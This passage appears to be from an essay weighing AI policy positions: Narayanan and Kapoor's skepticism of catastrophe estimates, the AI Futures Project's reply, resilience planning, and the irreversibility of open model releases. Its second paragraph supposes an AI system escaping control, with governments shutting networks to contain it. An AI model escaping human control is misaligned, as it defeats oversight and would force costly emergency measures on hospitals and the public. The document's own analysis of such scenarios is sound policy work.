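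Narayanan and Kapoor answer that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of such a catastrophe, and that a state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that others can reasonably reject. The AI Futures Project responds that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war, yet nobody concludes that nuclear war can be ignored. Its argument is stronger, because a lack of good estimates does not justify assuming that the risk is close to zero. But the lack of estimates does not justify every restriction either, and a ban that other countries evade may only delay the danger.

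Krueger's point is true of extinction itself, but resilience can also make extinction less likely. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes two ways. A more resilient society could survive some losses of control that would otherwise be unrecoverable. It could also survive its own emergency measures. To contain an escaped system, a government might have to shut down networks that hospitals and power companies depend on, and officials who expect this to kill thousands of people may hesitate too long. If hospitals can work offline for a week, officials can order the shutdown sooner. The same preparations would help during an ordinary cyberattack or a storm.

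Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to support open models cautiously for now, and to be ready to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect. But even if a government later forbids new releases, it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. It could more easily reverse a decision to divide oversight among several regulators, so a government that is unsure which view of AI is right could begin with measures that are easier to reverse.
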